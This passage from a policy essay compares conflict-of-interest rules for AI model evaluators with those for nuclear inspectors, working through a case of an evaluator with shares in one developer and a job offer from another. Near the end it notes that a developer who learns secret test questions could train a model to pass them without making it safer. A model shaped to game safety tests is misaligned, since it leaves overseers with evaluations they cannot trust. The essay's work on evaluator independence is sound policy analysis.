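The NRC's yearly visits to other sites would be harder to copy, because an AI evaluator who visited a rival developer would see trade secrets. METR guards against leaks by sharing information about an unreleased model only with the researchers directly involved, who refer to it by a code name, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026). A departing evaluator therefore has less to sell, but fewer colleagues can tell whether she went easy on the company she evaluated. At least one manager should have enough access to observe her work, as NRC managers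 observe inspectors on site.

Personal ties are another problem. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that if METR's staff had to be as independent as financial auditors, METR would probably have to recuse itself. METR could instead ask each evaluator to disclose such ties, as the NRC does with resident inspectors, and reassign people case by case. Excluding a whole organisation because some of its members have friends at a developer would leave very few qualified evaluators.

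### A worked case

Suppose an engineer leaves developer A with shares worth $1 million and joins a private evaluator. A year and a half later, while she is testing developer B's new model before its release, B's head of research asks whether she would like a job.

She had a conflict of interest before the message arrived, because A and B are competitors and a damaging report on B could raise the value of her shares in A. A rule against owning shares in the company under test, like Apollo's or Anthropic's, would not cover this conflict, because she owns nothing in B. If she worked for CAISI, the federal recusal law would apply only if the test could directly and predictably affect A's finances, a question that could take weeks to settle. The NRC's list of prohibited investments is simpler, because it applies whichever plant someone works on. A similar list of frontier developers would have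 required her to sell the shares or stay off the test.

The job offer gives her the opposite incentive, and probably a stronger one. To use invented figures, suppose a damaging report on B would raise A's value by 0.5%, adding $5,000 to the value of her shares. If the job at B is worth $2 million more to her than her present one, and a gentle report would make her 5 percentage points more likely to get it, being gentle is worth $100,000 to her, 20 times as much. If she was already hoping to work at B, she would have had the same incentive before B wrote to her, and no disclosure rule would have revealed it.

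Under a contract modelled on the federal standards, she could turn B down at once, report the approach and carry on. Any other answer, even a suggestion that they talk after the report comes out, would take her off the test. The evaluator would then have to give the work to a colleague, who might know nothing about the model, and either B would delay its release or the test would be less thorough. To limit the disruption, the evaluator could assign two people to each test from the start. The second person should also recheck any doubtful judgements she had made before B's message.

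If she takes the job, the evaluator should mention the move in its report, and B should keep her out of any discussion with the evaluator about that model. It is harder to keep B from using what she knows about the tests. A nuclear plant that learns what an inspector will look at can tidy up those areas but still has to fix the equipment. A developer that learns the test questions could train its next model to pass them without making it any safer. A confidentiality clause would forbid her to reveal them, but if she did, probably nobody outside B would find out. Before examining another of B's models, the evaluator would do better to replace every secret test she had seen.
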